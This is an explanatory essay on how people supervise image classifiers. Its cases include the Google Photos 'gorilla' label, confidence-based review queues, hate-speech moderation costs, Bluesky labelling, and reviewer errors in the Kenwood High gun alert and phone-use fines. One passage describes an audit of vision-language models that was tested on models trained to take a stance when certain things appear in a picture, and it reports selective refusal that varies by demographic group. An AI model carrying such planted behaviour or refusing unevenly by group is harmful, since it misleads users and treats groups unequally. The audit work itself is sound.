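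Outsiders can now do part of such an audit on public image collections. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) uses several AI models to label the apparent gender and ethnicity of people in an earlier LAION collection. Researchers can then count who appears in far more pictures than people could inspect, although according to the paper, automatic labels may bring in the biases of the models that produce them. Outsiders cannot do this with the private collection that Google used in 2015.

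More varied images should make errors rarer, but at six billion photos a day some will remain. Collecting the images also needs supervision. In 2019, Google wanted to scan more dark-skinned faces for a feature on Android phones, and its contractors reportedly sought out homeless people and students. Google executives called this "very disturbing".

There is better evidence that a lack of testing was to blame. Years after the Photos incident, a Google Nest home-security camera mistook some Black people for animals. The New York Times, citing an unnamed person familiar with the matter, reports that Google found the error in internal testing and fixed it before customers could use the product. If the account is right, Google was still producing classifiers with much the same fault, and testing kept this one from reaching customers with it. The testers had an advantage over those of 2015, because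 by then everyone at Google knew what to look for. But Flickr's mistakes had been in the news for more than five weeks when Alciné opened his app, so Google could have known to look for such errors before then.

Deborah Raji, a computer vision specialist then at New York University's AI Now Institute, told AlgorithmWatch that companies kept missing such faults because their teams were overwhelmingly white and male, and because in 2020 the companies were only beginning to set up formal processes for this kind of testing. They learned of errors mainly from outsiders, after many people had already suffered the effects.

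A person reviewing each label before the user saw it would certainly have stopped Alciné's folder from appearing. But checking every photo is as impractical in a photo library as on a social network, and the photos are private. Zunger asked for permission before examining one user's account, and most people would not want a stranger looking through their family pictures to check the label "beach". The app could ask users to confirm labels, but then they would still see the insult. Reviewing every label is therefore a poor remedy, even for a company that could pay for it. A targeted test costs little and can use pictures of people who have agreed to take part.

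### Blocking the label

Blocking a label takes one human decision, which then applies to every picture. It takes as little work as reading through the word list of an image collection, but checking for offensive words is not enough. "Gorilla" is a good word for a gorilla, so the reader has to ask what each word would mean if the classifier put it on the wrong picture.

Unlike the first fix, which apparently depended on face detection, a complete block ensures that Google Photos cannot label a person "gorilla", however badly the classifier errs. Margaret Mitchell, who joined Google after the incident and co-founded its Ethical AI group, supported removing the label "at least for a while". She told The New York Times that people rarely need to label a gorilla, and that the benefits of the label did not outweigh the harm of getting it wrong.

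The block is indeed only a small inconvenience to most users. Google says that nearly half a billion people search their photos in the app every month. If one in a thousand of them looks for an ape or a monkey, and each loses a minute scrolling, the block wastes about 8,300 hours a month in total. It matters more to a zookeeper or someone who studies apes, because the search fails on the pictures they need most. The app also shows "no results", so users may think their pictures are missing.

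Vicente Ordóñez, a computer scientist who studies image recognition, speculated in 2023 that Google and Apple might by then be able to tell apes from people, but still kept the temporary block because they did not want to risk their reputations. Their caution is understandable, because even a large test can miss rare errors. Suppose Google checked three million different photos of dark-skinned people and found no offensive label. The error rate for that group could still be close to one in a million. If the group appears in 1% of six billion daily uploads, that rate would allow up to 60 offensive labels a day, and in 2015 a single one made headlines around the world. A company that compares this risk with the inconvenience of a few failed searches for monkeys will keep the block.

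Blocking the label does not correct the classifier's underlying error, however, and may hide it. Users can no longer report that the label is wrong, and The New York Times notes that Google never let them judge the improvements it was making internally. Related words can still cause offence. Kayser-Bril found "Animal" and "Mammal" on pictures of dark-skinned characters years after Google had blocked "gorilla". A company can hardly block "animal" in a photo app, because so many ordinary searches depend on it.

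Some labels are too important to remove. A weapon detector, for example, would be useless without the label "gun". According to Raji, American schools, concert halls, apartment complexes and supermarkets use such detectors, which could easily have the same biases as Google Vision. After the thermometer test, Google kept the "gun" label but raised the confidence score required for Google Vision to return it. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms but misses more real guns, and it doesn't prevent wrong labels that have high scores.

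Google's block is defensible because this one error is very offensive and hard to rule out, and few people need the label. It is a poor substitute for supervision in general, since it covers only the words on the list, most of which were added because someone had complained.

### Newer vision models

Many recent systems are vision-language models, which answer questions about a picture in ordinary sentences. They have no fixed list of labels to check in advance, and the same insult can be worded in many ways. Blocking a word is therefore less effective, and testers have to examine whole answers.

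Liao, Deng and Ren (2026), in *VISTA*, audited six such models on 19 topics, using pictures that included demographic features, company logos and ideological symbols. Their method flags a model when its answers to a picture are unusually uniform and differ from those of the other models. They first tested the method on three models they had trained on small, biased datasets to take a particular stance whenever certain things appeared in a picture. The method detected them. In the audit, it marked 142 cases, or 1.2%, as highly suspicious.

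One pattern was selective refusal, in which the models declined to answer questions about demographic features at rates from 0 to 65%, depending on the group in the picture. A refusal prevents an insult much as a blocked label does, but the models may then answer questions about pictures of some groups and not others. Testers therefore need to count refusals separately for each group.

Liao and colleagues' results do not show whether current models still label people as animals or harmless objects as guns. AlgorithmWatch's method would be an easy way to find out, because testers only need to change the skin colour in a picture, ask the same question again and compare the answers. Comparing models with one another is less suited to this, because it would not reveal an error that all six models share.

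## Sending only flagged or uncertain images to people

Tests before release cannot rule out rare errors, and people can check only a small share of a classifier's decisions afterwards. Triage uses the classifier's own confidence scores to choose which decisions people check. It works well when most of the wrong decisions have low confidence scores.

### Two thresholds and a queue

Suppose a classifier scores every uploaded image from 0 to 1, with higher scores for images more likely to be prohibited. The operators set two thresholds, much as TikTok does when it labels training videos. The system automatically leaves up images that score below 0.2 and removes those that score above 0.95. It queues the rest for human review, and may show reviewers the image with the highest score first, the one with the most viewers or the one that has waited longest. The reviewer's decision settles the case,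 and developers can use it as a new training example.

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) describes such fixed thresholds as typical of social networks. The automatic decision is most likely to be wrong for images in the middle band, so human review should help most there.

If a wrong removal would do serious harm, operators can send every image above a single threshold to a person, so that the system removes nothing by itself.

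### Rare categories and false alarms

A formula shows how strongly precision depends on prevalence. If π is the prevalence, *R* the recall and *F* the false positive rate, the system correctly flags a share π*R* of all images and wrongly flags a share (1 − π)*F*. Therefore:

precision = π*R* ÷ (π*R* + (1 − π)*F*)

If a classifier with 99% recall and a 0.1% false positive rate screens 1 million images, of which 100 are prohibited, it flags 99 of the prohibited images and about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 99 of the about 1,099 flagged images are prohibited, so precision is 9%. The table shows the same classifier at other levels of prevalence.

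| Prohibited images per million | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 990 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 100 | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 10 | 10 | 1,000 | 1% |

The number of false alarms barely changes between rows because nearly all the images in each row are harmless. With 100 prohibited images per million, the classifier would have to flag only about one in 91,000 harmless images, instead of one in 1,000, to reach 90% precision.

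This classifier is excellent for choosing which images people should review, because it cuts the number about 900-fold. Reviewers would need 1,389 hours to look at all million images for five seconds each, but only 92 hours to spend five minutes on each flagged image. They will still make some mistakes, but they have time to look properly. If the system removed flagged images without review, it would remove about 1,000 innocent images along with 99 prohibited ones.

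### Moving the threshold

Suppose the operators raise the flagging threshold, which cuts the false positive rate in the example to 0.01% and recall to 80%. Precision rises to 44% and the system flags only about 180 images, but it misses 20 prohibited images instead of one.

Google's house-number system used selective classification, keeping only answers above a confidence threshold. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (2026) explains that an ideal confidence score would rank every correct answer above every wrong one. Operators could then remove all errors by reviewing only the bottom of the list.

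Real scores can come fairly close. *ShiftGuard* (2026) reports a test in which the classifier got 708 of 10,000 images wrong. The researchers ranked its answers by entropy, which is low when the classifier puts nearly all its probability on one category and high when it spreads the probability over several. The table shows how many errors would remain if people reviewed the least certain answers.

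| Answers sent to people | Errors among them | Answers accepted automatically | Errors among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10,000 | 708 |
| 1,000 | 427 | 9,000 | 281 |
| 2,000 | 610 | 8,000 | 98 |
| 3,000 | 665 | 7,000 | 43 |
| 5,000 | 700 | 5,000 | 8 |

Reviewing the least certain tenth of the answers would expose 60% of the errors. The remaining errors take more work to find. Among the 1,000 least certain answers, a reviewer would find an error in nearly every second image. If a five-second check costs two cents, that is about five cents per error. Among the 5,000 most certain answers, she would have to check 625 images per error, which costs about 13 dollars.

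Operators can choose the threshold by measuring errors on a small set of images that people have labelled. *ShiftGuard* used 1,000 such images and aimed for an error rate of at most 5% among accepted answers. With the resulting threshold, the system accepted the AI's answers for 85% of the test images, and about 2% of those answers were wrong. The method leaves a wide safety margin because its guarantee has to hold for 315 possible rules at once.

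### Confident errors

The main weakness of triage is that a wrong answer with a high confidence score never reaches a person. Only eight of the 5,000 most certain answers in *ShiftGuard* were wrong. But if a platform with a billion images also trusted the most certain half of its answers, the same error rate would produce 800,000 unreviewed errors.

*CropCop* (2026), which describes a plant health classifier with 120 categories, counts such errors at several confidence thresholds. In the version compressed for small devices, 82 wrong answers had a confidence above 0.95, and 18 of those were above 0.99. None were above 0.999, but a threshold that strict would presumably also send many correct answers to people.

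Adding another signal does not necessarily help. *ShiftGuard* tested feature distance, which measures roughly how far an image lies from familiar examples in the network's internal representation. Ranking by distance alone left 48 errors among the 5,000 most trusted answers, and combining three signals left 34. Entropy alone did better than both, and its advantage was greatest among the most trusted answers, where reviewers are least likely to see an error.

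*VL-Calibration* (2026) examined 1,000 answers from vision-language models by hand and found that most of the overconfident mistakes came from visual details the model had invented or misread. In other cases, the model had relied on what is usually true instead of what the picture showed. But the paper counted any confidence above 0.40 as high, so a system with a higher cutoff for skipping human review would still have sent many of these answers to a person.

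Confident errors can also persist through retraining. Lykouris and Weng point out that people label only the posts that the system sends them. If a classifier gives low scores to a new kind of abusive image, nobody reviews or labels those images, and the next version learns nothing about them. Auditing a sample of the automatic decisions can supply some of the missing labels, but it finds few errors per hour of work. Lykouris and Weng propose also sending reviewers some posts chosen mainly because their labels would improve later decisions. Their algorithm allows only one such post to wait for review at a time, so that the extra work does not overload the reviewers.

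### When the scores themselves are unreliable

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the classifier is right. For example, 90% of answers with a score of 0.9 should be correct. Calibration helps operators choose a threshold, but it does not remove confident errors, since one in 100 answers with a calibrated score of 0.99 is still wrong.

For triage, the order of a classifier's scores matters more than their exact values, so calibrated scores can still be useless. If a classifier gets 93% of images right and gives every image a score of 0.93, it is perfectly calibrated, but reviewers can't use the scores to find the 7% it got wrong.

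Correcting a classifier's overconfidence may not improve the choice of images sent to people. Temperature scaling, a common method, can correct general overconfidence by dividing the classifier's raw scores by a single number before turning them into probabilities. With only two categories, it leaves the order of the images unchanged, so a team that reviews the 1,000 least certain images will see the same 1,000 as before. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (2026) reports that temperature scaling did not help in its experiments, and explains that the method cannot create a useful signal where there is none.

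*Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports an extreme case in which the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 2,000 questions about pictures with an average confidence of 0.999 but got only 55.6% right. Every score was at least 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have sent none of the 888 wrong answers to a person. The researchers suspect that the way they calculated confidence from very short answers was partly to blame. On a second collection of pictures, the pattern was reversed, and no single threshold suited both tasks. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is an older and fairly small model, and larger ones may well do better, but operators should test a model's scores on their own task before relying on them.

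Companies also have to repeat the test. *CropCop* warns that its calibration figures apply only to pictures like those in its test, and earlier research has found that confidence estimates get worse when the data change. A threshold chosen on last year's uploads may fail when a new camera filter becomes popular. One person could label 1,000 new images in about an hour and a half, at five seconds each, so a company has little excuse for skipping the repeat test.

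### Learning to defer

Simple triage considers only how certain the classifier is, not whether the available reviewer would do any better. Learning to defer is a family of methods that consider both. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) traces the approach to papers from 2018 and 2020, in which a system either makes a prediction or hands the case to a human expert. The system should hand over a case when

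chance that the classifier is wrong > chance that the expert is wrong + cost of asking

Suppose the classifier has a 30% chance of being wrong about an image, and the system counts asking an expert as 5% of an error. The system should ask an expert who gets such images wrong 10% of the time, because 10% plus 5% is less than 30%, but not one who gets them wrong 40% of the time.

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests the idea on CIFAR10H, a collection of small photographs with labels from many people. The researchers divided the labels among three simulated experts and added errors so that each expert was good at only some categories. They compared the learned method with a simple rule that accepted the classifier's answer at a confidence of 0.5 or more and otherwise picked an expert at random. The learned method sent pictures to more suitable experts, whose answers were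 substantially more accurate. It can therefore learn who is good at what, though the differences between real reviewers are probably less tidy. On a social network, the method may be most useful for sending a post to someone who knows its language and region.

People can also write the rules for when to trust the model, as moderators do in *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022). The model then acts alone only where those rules apply. Such a rule can catch errors the model makes with high confidence, which a score threshold would miss, but only if a moderator has noticed the pattern.

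### Queues that grow and shrink

Early versions of learning to defer assumed that asking a person carried a fixed penalty and brought an immediate answer. In practice, answers take longer when many cases are waiting. With fixed thresholds, a surge of uncertain uploads fills the queue, and harmful images stay up while they wait. On a quiet day, reviewers may run out of work while errors with scores just outside the range sent for review go uncorrected.

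Lykouris and Weng's algorithm sets a higher threshold for human review when more posts are waiting. For each kind of post, it estimates the average hourly harm of leaving a post up, *a*, and the average hourly loss from removing it, *b*, counting both harmful and harmless posts. Without review, the system takes the action with the smaller loss, so the expected loss over a post's lifetime of ℓ hours is ℓ × min(*a*, *b*). The algorithm sends the post to a person only if this loss, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of similar posts already waiting.

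By the same formula, the most borderline posts are not always the best ones to review. Suppose half the posts in one group do 0.1 units of harm an hour and the other half do 0.1 units of good. The average is zero, right on the border, but leaving them all up or removing them all loses an average of only 0.05 units an hour per post. In another group, 80% of posts do 3 units of good an hour and 20% do 4 units of harm. Without review, the system should clearly leave these up, but that loses an average of 0.8 units an hour per post, so reviewing them is 16 times as valuable.

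In Lykouris and Weng's model, the average loss from using only machines or only people grows at least in proportion to the maximum lifetime of a post. With their algorithm, it grows no faster than the square root of that lifetime. They support this with proofs and simulations rather than a trial on a platform, and they assume that reviewers always judge a post's harm correctly.

### A day of tweets

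Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, offer the strongest reply to the claim that human supervision is impractical at this scale. They started with all 375 million public tweets, including retweets, posted during 24 hours in September 2022, shortly before Elon Musk bought Twitter. They sampled the original tweets in eight languages and from four countries where most tweets were in English. Three trained annotators judged each of the 540,000 sampled tweets by Twitter's rules on hateful conduct. On average across the languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, or about 225,000 a day.

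Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Twitter had removed them only slightly more often than other tweets, whereas being a scam raised a tweet's chance of removal by 29 percentage points. Twitter could evidently remove some kinds of content, so the low removal rate for hateful tweets does not by itself show that removing them was impossible.

The researchers then tested whether classifiers could do better. They compared widely used open-source classifiers with Perspective API, a commercial service that scores text for toxicity, and kept the best one for each language. None of these had a threshold that gave both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, a large language model, found most of the hate but also flagged a great many harmless tweets. Many of the best classifiers' false positives were merely rude, and others quoted hateful language to discuss it. Fully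 automatic removal would therefore either take down much legitimate speech or leave most of the hate online.

The same classifiers were much better at ranking tweets. About half of all hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores. At the average prevalence, a reviewer would find hate in about one of every 22 tweets in that group, compared with one in 345 tweets drawn at random. A classifier far too inaccurate to remove tweets on its own can therefore still help a reviewer find about 16 times as many hateful tweets for the same number reviewed.

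Tonneau and colleagues simulated what reviewers could achieve with this ranking. They multiplied each tweet's hate score by the logarithm of one plus its early engagement, meaning the likes, replies and shares it received in its first ten minutes. Moderators then worked down the list, with three people judging every tweet and each person judging 100 tweets an hour. If *M* moderators work *h* hours a day at *r* tweets an hour, and *k* of them must see each of *V* daily tweets, the share they can review is

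*p* = *M* × *r* × *h* ÷ (*k* × *V*)

With the staff Twitter had reported, review prevented only 24.5% of the exposure to hate, averaged over the six languages with staffing figures. English, French and German users would have seen noticeably less of it, but Arabic, Spanish and Portuguese remained practically unmoderated. The researchers then calculated what it would cost to do better, as a share of Twitter's 2021 revenue of $5.08 billion.

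| Goal | Reviewers per tweet | English | All eight languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevent 80% of exposure to hate | 3 | 1.3% | 7.9% |
| Prevent 80% of exposure to hate | 1 | 0.4% | 2.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 3 | 8.2% | 16.6% |
| Review 80% of hateful tweets | 1 | 2.7% | 5.5% |

For English, 1.3% of revenue is about 66 million dollars a year, which at 20 dollars an hour pays for roughly 1,100 moderators on duty for eight hours every day. They could review about 300,000 tweets a day, less than 1% of the English tweets. Reviewing so few tweets is enough because engagement is very uneven. Two thirds of hateful tweets got no engagement in their first ten minutes, and the top 11% received 80% of the engagement.

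Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate stays online because of how platforms spend their money, not because of technical limits. Their calculation supports this well for English and German, but less well for all eight languages together, because the expense, 7.9% of revenue, is heavy and much of it goes to languages such as Arabic and Turkish, in which the classifiers rank hate poorly. The estimate also covers only wages, not training, management or software. But it assumes three reviewers for every tweet, which is more than most platforms use, and a single reviewer would cut the wage bill by two thirds.

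The saving also depends on tolerating a good deal of hate that few people see. This is reasonable for insults, but not for images of child abuse, which nobody should see. For those images, the cost of finding 80% of the items is more relevant, though a fifth would still remain online.

The simulation has other limits. It covers text on one platform on one day, and images may rank better or worse. It assumes that moderators recognise all the hate they see and remove it in time, but no moderators worked through the list. The annotators agreed only moderately about which tweets were hateful, offensive or neutral. The simulation also uses early engagement both to rank the tweets and to measure the exposure prevented, although that engagement has already happened by the time anyone can review them. The result therefore depends on whether the tweets that attract attention in the first ten minutes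 also attract most of it later. This is plausible, but a trial with real moderators would be much better evidence.

### What labelling delays reveal about Bluesky

Bluesky, a social network with about 40 million users, publishes its moderation labels, so outsiders can study a working system. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026) analysed the labels on 10.7 million posts from 2025. It measured the time between a post and its label, assuming that a label applied within seconds comes from a machine and one applied after hours or days probably involves a person.

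The delays fell into two clear groups. The median was 5.5 seconds for "porn" and 10.2 seconds for "self-harm", but 8.4 days for "rude" and 10.8 days for "threat". The five fast labels, which cover sexual, graphic and self-harm content, make up about 93% of the total. Bluesky's own transparency report broadly confirms the division, though it attributes 18% of the "nudity" labels and 8% of those for self-harm to people. The delays don't measure how carefully anyone looked at a post, since a label that arrives after eight days may follow a late complaint and a five-second look.

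Singh and colleagues also checked by hand a sample with about the same number of posts for each of nine labels, and agreed that 83.7% of the posts were harmful. Weighted by how often Bluesky uses each label, the figure would be about 95%, because "porn" is by far the most common label and all 111 sampled posts with it were harmful. Agreement was lowest for "rude", at 51%, but most of those posts were replies, and the annotators had not seen the conversation.

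Recall was much worse. Among 1,000 random posts, the annotators found 27 harmful ones, of which Bluesky had labelled only six. With so few cases, the true recall could be between about 11% and 41%. All six labels were automatic. None of the 17 posts that called for human judgement had a label, probably because moderators mostly see only what users report or a program flags.

For images, the automatic labels depend on scores from Hive, a company that sells image classifiers, and on fixed thresholds in Bluesky's published code. The "self-harm" label, for example, requires a score of at least 0.96. Singh and colleagues checked 336 unlabelled posts that closely resembled labelled ones and found 36 harmful posts that neither Bluesky nor the published code had flagged. In 22 of them, a relevant score was between 0.55 and the threshold. In the other 14, Hive had given high scores for features that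 the code ignored.

Under these rules, an image that scores 0.89 for sexual activity gets the same treatment as one that scores 0.10. A review band starting at 0.55 would have sent the 22 near misses to a person. Singh and colleagues did not measure how many harmless images reviewers would also have had to check. The published code dates from 2024, and Bluesky may have changed it since.

The band would not help with errors above the threshold. Singh and colleagues found a group of posts labelled as self-harm that showed an 1863 photograph of an enslaved man's scarred back. People had shared it to protest against the erasure of the history of slavery. If the published rules applied, the classifier must have assigned the self-harm label with at least 96% confidence.

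### Limiting what enters the queue

Triage reduces the work per upload, but the number of uploads can keep growing. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, argues that institutions should limit the inflow itself. If *V* is the number of items that need review in a given period, *L* the time each one takes and *C* the reviewers' available time, then proper review is possible only when

*V* × *L* ≤ *C*

If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers keeps up with it for only about 2.6 years (ln 2 ÷ ln 1.3). Naito proposes capping the hours people spend on review and carrying unfinished cases over to the next period. The cap keeps reviewers from having to rush, but it does not keep the backlog short, so institutions must also slow admissions. Under his proposal, people who submit unusually many or unusually long documents would have to wait in person, under a verified identity, for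 each additional one. He prefers waiting to a fee because rich submitters could just pay the fee.

Naito wrote the proposal for patent offices, courts and scientific peer review, and he describes it as theoretical. In his simulations, which use assumed values, it delays overload by a median of three years compared with improving supervision alone. It fits photo uploads less well, because a patent office has to examine every application it accepts, whereas a platform needs to review only a tiny share of its images. By Naito's formula, the 900-fold reduction from triage in the earlier example would offset about 26 years of growth at 30% a year, although large platforms have already used up much of that gain. Limiting everyone's photo uploads to reduce reviewers' workload would be disproportionate.

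It makes more sense for a platform to hold back only the flagged images until someone has looked at them, or to restrict uploads from new accounts when the queue is long. In the example with 1 million images, holding back every flagged image would delay about 1,000 harmless photographs to keep 99 prohibited ones offline. A delay of a few hours would inconvenience the people who posted them, but much less than a wrongful removal would.

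## What human reviewers miss when they check AI alerts

Choosing the right images for review helps only if reviewers notice what is wrong with them. People are more likely to miss things they rarely see, and they tend to agree with a machine that is usually right. A reviewer's correct decision can also have no effect if someone else acts without knowing about it, as happened at a school near Baltimore in 2025.

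### Why people miss rare targets

In 2005, the psychologists Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search artificial baggage images for a target. When the share of images containing one fell from 50% to 1%, the share of targets people missed quadrupled, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets when at most 10% of images contain one, as *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes.

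Experts also miss targets more often when those targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*. They added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the routine work of a hospital's breast screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers in routine work, and because the cases were the same, the difficulty of the images cannot explain the difference.

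Reviewers miss things partly because they stop looking too soon. According to *Eye movement feedback fails to improve visual search performance*, searchers who rarely find a target inspect less of each image before deciding it contains none. They also become more reluctant to report a target, which reduces both false alarms and correct detections. However, *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no increase in misses for rare targets, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy.

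In the earlier example with 100 prohibited images in a million, triage raised their share from 0.01% of all images to 9% of the queue. That is still low enough that people in laboratory experiments miss many targets. The classifier put 99 of the 100 prohibited images in the queue, but if reviewers missed 40% of those, they would remove only about 59.

When most alerts in a queue are correct, the classifier's mistakes are the rare items. A reviewer who sees one wrong alert in a hundred may get used to confirming alerts, just as a baggage screener gets used to clearing bags. This is an inference, because the experiments tested searches for objects rather than for a machine's mistakes, but research on automation bias also suggests it.

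### Fatigue and quotas

People watching for rare signals generally detect fewer of them over time. Psychologists call this kind of sustained attention vigilance. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the older vigilance experiments used brief signals, whereas a radiologist can keep an image on the screen as long as she likes. A tired reviewer can therefore make up for a lapse by looking again, if she has time.

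A quota can leave reviewers too little time to check alerts properly. Suppose a reviewer must decide on 2,000 alerts in a seven-hour shift, or one every 12.6 seconds. Confirming an alert takes her ten seconds, but rejecting one takes a minute because she has to look closely and write down a reason. If 200 of the alerts are wrong, she needs eight hours and 20 minutes to reject them all and confirm the rest. A colleague who confirms everything finishes in about five and a half hours.

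These numbers are invented, but any quota that counts only decisions favours the quicker answer. If rejecting an alert were quicker than confirming it, the same quota would encourage reviewers to dismiss real violations.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without checking it enough. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 1999 aviation experiment by Linda Skitka and colleagues, in which people followed automated recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when they had automation. In research from 2020, dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

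*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, often to make unfamiliar judgements such as whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers earn more by finishing quickly and have no stake in the answer. Studies of experts doing their usual work found much weaker evidence of the bias or none.

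This is encouraging for hospitals, but less so for a moderation centre with strict quotas. Its reviewers may know the rules well, but they have some of the same reasons to hurry as the Mechanical Turk workers. The survey suggests that much of the automation bias in experiments comes from a lack of incentive to check, and employers can change that incentive.

A more accurate classifier makes the remaining errors harder to find, because a reviewer has good reason to trust it and rarely sees it fail. *Confirmation bias* (2025) studied people judging the output of an AI they knew was usually right, and concluded that giving them meaningful help is not simple. Agreeing with such a system is often sensible, but it defeats the purpose of a review if the reviewer would have agreed whatever the picture showed.

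### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

The public schools of Baltimore County, Maryland, use Omnilert, a program that searches camera footage for guns. According to the district's *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), trained safety staff confirm or cancel each alert, and they notify the police only if they confirm it. Principals and other staff also receive the alerts, but only for information.

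On 20 October 2025, the program flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student waiting outside Kenwood High School with three friends after football practice. He had been holding a bag of Doritos. IBTimes UK's *AI Flags Bag of Doritos as Gun* reports that the alert had a confidence of 90%, according to a court complaint the four students later filed.

People reviewed the alert twice. Omnilert's staff looked first. The company told CBS News, in *Baltimore County students sue over AI system*, that the image closely resembled a gun and that its staff had verified it and passed it on within seconds. The school system received the alert at 7:04 p.m. By 7:06, its executive director of school safety, a school safety manager and a county police sergeant had examined and cancelled it. The complaint says they recognised the object as a bag of crisps.

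The police came because the principal did not know about the cancellation. The Baltimore Banner's *IG says no bias found after AI tool said student had a gun* reports the finding by Maryland's Inspector General for Education that the principal had opened the link in the original text message, watched the video and enlarged the picture. The cancellation came in another text message, which someone looking closely at a picture on a phone could easily overlook.

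At 7:17, she reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. It was after school hours, so he called the local precinct, and the first officer arrived at 7:23. According to the complaint, officers, many with guns drawn, made the four students kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. They found no gun.

The doubt about the picture was also dropped as the alert was passed on. The principal had written that the object "might not" be a weapon, according to UA.News' *US students sue over AI weapon alert triggered by chips*, which summarises an Ars Technica report, but the officers were responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. The complaint says they had the picture but did not look at it before drawing their guns, WMAR-2 News' *Students sue Baltimore County schools, police* reports. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

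The three officials did what human supervision requires and cancelled the alert in about two minutes, but any of the 15 people who had received it could still call the police. If each had an independent 1% chance of overlooking a cancellation and calling, about 14% of cancelled alerts would still bring officers to a school. Sending an alert to more people can therefore make a false alarm more dangerous, even if each person is careful.

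Checking the alerts takes little staff time. The students' lawyer says the county gets 12 false positives a day. If three people each spent two minutes on every one, that would take 72 minutes of staff time a day. With over 7,000 cameras in the county, 12 a day is only about one false alarm per camera every 19 months. Yet the Inspector General found that fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 had required anyone to call the police.

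The lawsuit treats the other 99% as false positives, according to WSVN's *Maryland high students filed lawsuit after chips bag triggered armed police response*. That may overstate the error rate somewhat, because a correct alert about something like a police officer's gun would not require a call either. Still, real threats are so rare among the alerts that reviewers may become too ready to cancel. Omnilert says it sends people anything that could be a firearm because missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome, but frequent false alarms make reviewers more likely to miss one.

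Reviewers also cannot correct a false negative, because it produces no alert for them to check. In January 2025, a student shot and killed a 16-year-old at Antioch High School in Nashville, which also used Omnilert. According to Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* (2026), the company said the gun was not visible to the cameras running the detector.

The Inspector General found no racial bias in the Kenwood alert. According to The Baltimore Banner, the software looks at moving objects and does not consider a person's race. But a classifier can make more mistakes with one racial group even when race is not an input, as the photo apps did. A better test would compare the number of false alerts for each group with how often that group appears on camera. Allen's grandfather also doubted that the principal would have alerted the authorities about white students,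 which no test of the software could settle.

### The driver who was scratching his head

A reviewer in the Netherlands confirmed a mistake they could have spotted in the photo. In October 2023, a police camera system called Monocam photographed Tim Hansen, who works on image-analysis software, driving with one hand at the side of his head. He was wrongly fined 380 euros for using a phone.

According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, Hansen seems at first glance to be on the phone in the photograph, but a closer look shows that his hand is empty and he is scratching his head. The person who checked the photograph and approved the fine missed this.

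Hansen suspected that the program took a hand near the head as a sign of a phone. He told the Belgian newspaper HLN about an experiment in which an AI identified an object as a pen when he held it in his hand and as a toothbrush when it was near a mouth. People use context in the same way, and a hurried reviewer who expects a phone may see one. The review then adds little independent evidence, because the person and the program are relying on the same misleading clue.

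Hansen recommended training the system on more pictures of drivers with nothing in their hands. He also contested the fine, but a decision could take up to 26 weeks, according to East Coast Radio's *AI traffic cam gets it wrong, motorist fined R7,000*.

A similar error occurred in Queensland, Australia. Mulach's *How did AI and humans get this mobile phone fine so wrong?* describes a driver who was fined 1,161 Australian dollars for having a phone on his lap, although his phone was mounted on the windscreen. The authorities withdrew the fine after the car magazine CarExpert investigated.

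In Victoria, another Australian state, independent officers check the images that software has flagged, and the police then review every offence and decide whether to issue a fine, according to the Victorian Government's *Distracted driver and seatbelt detection cameras*. The second review may still miss the same mistake as the first if both reviewers know that the software suspects an offence and both see the same ambiguous photograph.

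Two well-publicised fines cannot show how often reviewers make such mistakes. A road authority could find out by mixing a random sample of its fines with photographs of drivers the software had cleared, then asking new reviewers to judge them without knowing which were which. Some photographs would remain ambiguous, but an authority should not issue a fine when careful reviewers cannot agree on what the photograph shows.

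### Live facial recognition in London

London's Metropolitan Police uses live facial recognition to look for wanted people in the street. Cameras scan the faces of passers-by, and a program compares them with a watchlist of about 17,000 people (Reuters, *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty*, 2026). When the program finds a possible match, it alerts an officer in a control van, and officers on the street can then speak to the person.

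The Metropolitan Police's latest annual figures for live facial recognition cover September 2024 to September 2025. According to the Met, the system scanned more than 3 million faces and produced ten false alerts. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests from these deployments. The force had not published a newer edition as of November 2026, according to Biometric Update's *UK unveils plan for police facial recognition guardrails and oversight*. Biometric Update's *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* reports separate police figures of 4.2 million faces and more than 1,100 arrests "last year".

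Two six-month trials also produced figures. Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026) gives the Met's results for cameras on street furniture in Croydon, south London. Biometric Update reports the results of British Transport Police, a separate force, at London railway stations.

| Deployment | Faces scanned | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Arrests |
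|---|---|---|---|---|
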